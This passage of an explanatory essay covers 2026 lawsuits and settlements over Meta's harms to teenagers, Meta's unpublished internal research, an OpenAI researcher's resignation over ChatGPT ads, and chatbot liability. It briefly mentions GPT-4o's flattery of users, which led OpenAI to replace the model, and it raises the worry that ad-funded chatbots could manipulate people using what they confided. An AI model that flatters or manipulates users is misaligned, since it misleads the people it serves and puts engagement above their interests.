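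The first verdict does not seem to have made every later claim valuable. R.K.C., a Florida minor, dropped his suit against Meta days before jury selection, and Meta said it had paid him nothing. Legal observers told the Daily Journal that such early results are better evidence of each side's strategy than of how thousands of pending cases will end. In the next case, a teenager accused Meta of causing her depression and eating disorder, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Meta settled on 30 October, and Snap settled the next Monday.

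New Mexico used the same approach against Meta. Its lawyers deliberately did not sue the company as a publisher, according to a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice, and concentrated on how it had designed and maintained its products. In March a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law, each with a $5,000 penalty:

75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million

In his August ruling, which also covered Meta's chatbots, Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers, Tech Policy Press reports. He ordered the company to finance a $567 million fund and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day.

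### What the states' settlement reversed

The largest case went to trial in federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Twenty-nine states accused Meta of designing features that encourage compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks. Meta settled eight days later, and the judge approved the agreement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

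The settlement reversed two of Meta's earlier decisions for users under 18. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists bans on showing these users like counts and offering them filters that imitate cosmetic procedures. EPIC, a privacy group, describes the like counts as hidden "by default", which is a weaker rule if teenagers can switch them back on. Either version is stricter than the setting Meta chose in 2021.

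Meta must also limit teenagers to two hours a day and block the app between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the restriction. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour. Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) reports a guaranteed payment of $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other major companies adopt comparable protections. Scientific American gives slightly higher figures and names YouTube and TikTok as the companies that would have to join.

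These conditions address the problem of one company acting alone. If only Instagram shuts down at midnight, some teenagers will switch to TikTok, and Instagram will lose usage without helping them sleep more. The conditions also suit Meta, which would rather not be the only company with a time limit. An AI company that withdraws a companion feature faces the same problem, and several of the Chinese users who lost their characters in 2026 tried to recreate them elsewhere.

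The money is less of a deterrent than the total makes it seem. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). Spread over ten years, even the full $17.1 billion comes to $1.71 billion a year, or less than 1% of that revenue. The restrictions on use could cost Meta more, because they limit how long teenagers spend in the app and therefore how many ads they see.

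The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, welcomed the changes but argued that they did little to change the systems that choose what children see. The settlement does offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalised, but they have to choose it.

### Evidence from the files

The lawsuits also produced evidence of how Meta handled its own research. In 2020, its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study in which people stopped using Facebook and Instagram. According to TechSpot, those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and negative comparison with others. Meta ended the project and did not publish the results. The Jakarta Post (2025) based its account on filings by US school districts that are suing Meta and describe the findings as causal evidence of harm.

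Meta internally attributed the results to press coverage that had already persuaded people that social media was bad for them. The objection is reasonable, because people know when they have given up an app, and someone who expects to feel better may report feeling better. The 2026 experiment in which ChatGPT users were paid to give up AI assistants has the same weakness. But this is a reason to run a better study, such as one that also records how people sleep or how often they see friends. At least one Meta researcher argued internally that the results did point to a causal link.

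Instagram's "Take a Break" feature reminds people to pause after they have been scrolling for some time. Meta announced that more than 90% of users who turned it on kept it on. The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less* reports that, according to internal documents, only 1.8% of teenagers used it. Both figures can be correct because the first covers only people who had turned the reminder on, which about 98% of teenagers had not done.

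Mosseri testified in Oakland that the feature had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped". Meta has since turned it on by default for teenagers (Fortune, 2026). Few teenagers may have hidden their like counts, since they would also have had to find the setting first. An AI company that offers a warmth setting or a parental control instead of withdrawing a feature should therefore publish how many people use that setting or control.

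The trial also showed how a warning can fail to reach a decision-maker. A 2023 presentation by Instagram staff found that content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders had an audience two and a half times larger among teenagers than among adults. A company lawyer told them to remove such figures to "limit" Instagram head Adam Mosseri's "exposure to this information", according to messages described in Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*. Mosseri testified that he hadn't known about this. If that is true, he was making decisions about teenagers' safety without figures his staff had prepared for him.

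Meta says that its opponents quote selectively, and it said the same about the New Mexico documents on its AI characters. A trial partly corrects for this, because the company can present other documents and question witnesses. The Los Angeles jury heard Meta's side for weeks and still found against it. The Oakland case ended before a jury could decide, so the evidence there is less tested.

### Advertising and subscriptions

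Zoë Hitzig, an economist who spent two years at OpenAI helping shape how it built and priced its models, thinks the company is repeating Facebook's mistakes. She resigned on 9 February 2026, the day OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained her reasons in the New York Times. Tangermann recalls in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that Sam Altman had called advertising a "last resort" two years earlier.

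Hitzig does not object to all advertising. She accepts that models are expensive to run and that advertisements bring in money, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). But she worries about what people have told ChatGPT. They have confided medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden motive. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* reports her warning that a company could use this record to manipulate people.

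*OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* describes how the researcher, Hitzig, compares OpenAI's promises with Facebook's. She argues that Facebook once promised users control over their data, and that such promises weakened as the business grew. Before its advertising test began, OpenAI had responded to such concerns by saying that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see people's conversations. Hitzig doubts that the company will keep to its rules once it depends on the revenue.

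Advertising also changes what a company gains from longer use. Suppose a user pays a monthly fee F and chats for h hours. Each hour costs the company c in computing and brings in a from advertisements. The company's monthly profit from that user is:

profit = F + h × (a − c)

Without advertisements, each extra hour of use loses the company money, but advertisements can make those hours profitable. As an invented example, if computing costs 10 cents an hour, 30 more hours cost the company $3. If advertisements bring in 15 cents an hour, the same 30 hours make a profit of $1.50.

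Extra use has been profitable for social media companies from the start, because showing one more post costs almost nothing. A chatbot has to generate each reply, so for many users the advertising revenue from extra use remains below the computing cost unless advertisers pay well or computing gets cheaper. Character.AI began selling advertisements in 2025 and still took in less than it spent on computing. The comparison with Facebook therefore better describes how chatbot companies may earn money in the future than how they earn it now.

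People have also carried habits between the two industries. Fidji Simo, who announced the first delay to ChatGPT's erotic mode, ran the Facebook app before she joined OpenAI. At Meta, Zuckerberg and Mosseri dealt with both social media and AI products, and Mosseri co-wrote the company's 2025 plans for parental controls on its AI characters. Because of this background, these executives had already seen which complaints ended in court, though it doesn't show that they would make the same choices again.

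### Ranked posts and generated speech

Evelyn Douek distinguishes between hosting users' posts and producing content through a chatbot. This difference affects what a company can fix and what it may be held responsible for.

When Facebook's researchers wanted less outrage in the News Feed, they could change the number of points for a reshare without removing any posts. OpenAI could not adjust GPT-4o's flattery as precisely, so it replaced the whole model, and some users mourned it. Users do not appear to have mourned Snapchat's speed filter in the same way.

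AI companies are also in a different legal position. Kaley G.M.'s lawyers had to build their case around design because of Section 230. The families who sued Character.AI and OpenAI could base theirs on the conversations, since no other user wrote the chatbot's messages. Courts have not settled how far Section 230 or the right to free speech protects a chatbot's output. But if a jury can hold Instagram responsible while ignoring everything posted there, an AI company will find it hard to argue that it deserves more protection for messages its own product generated.
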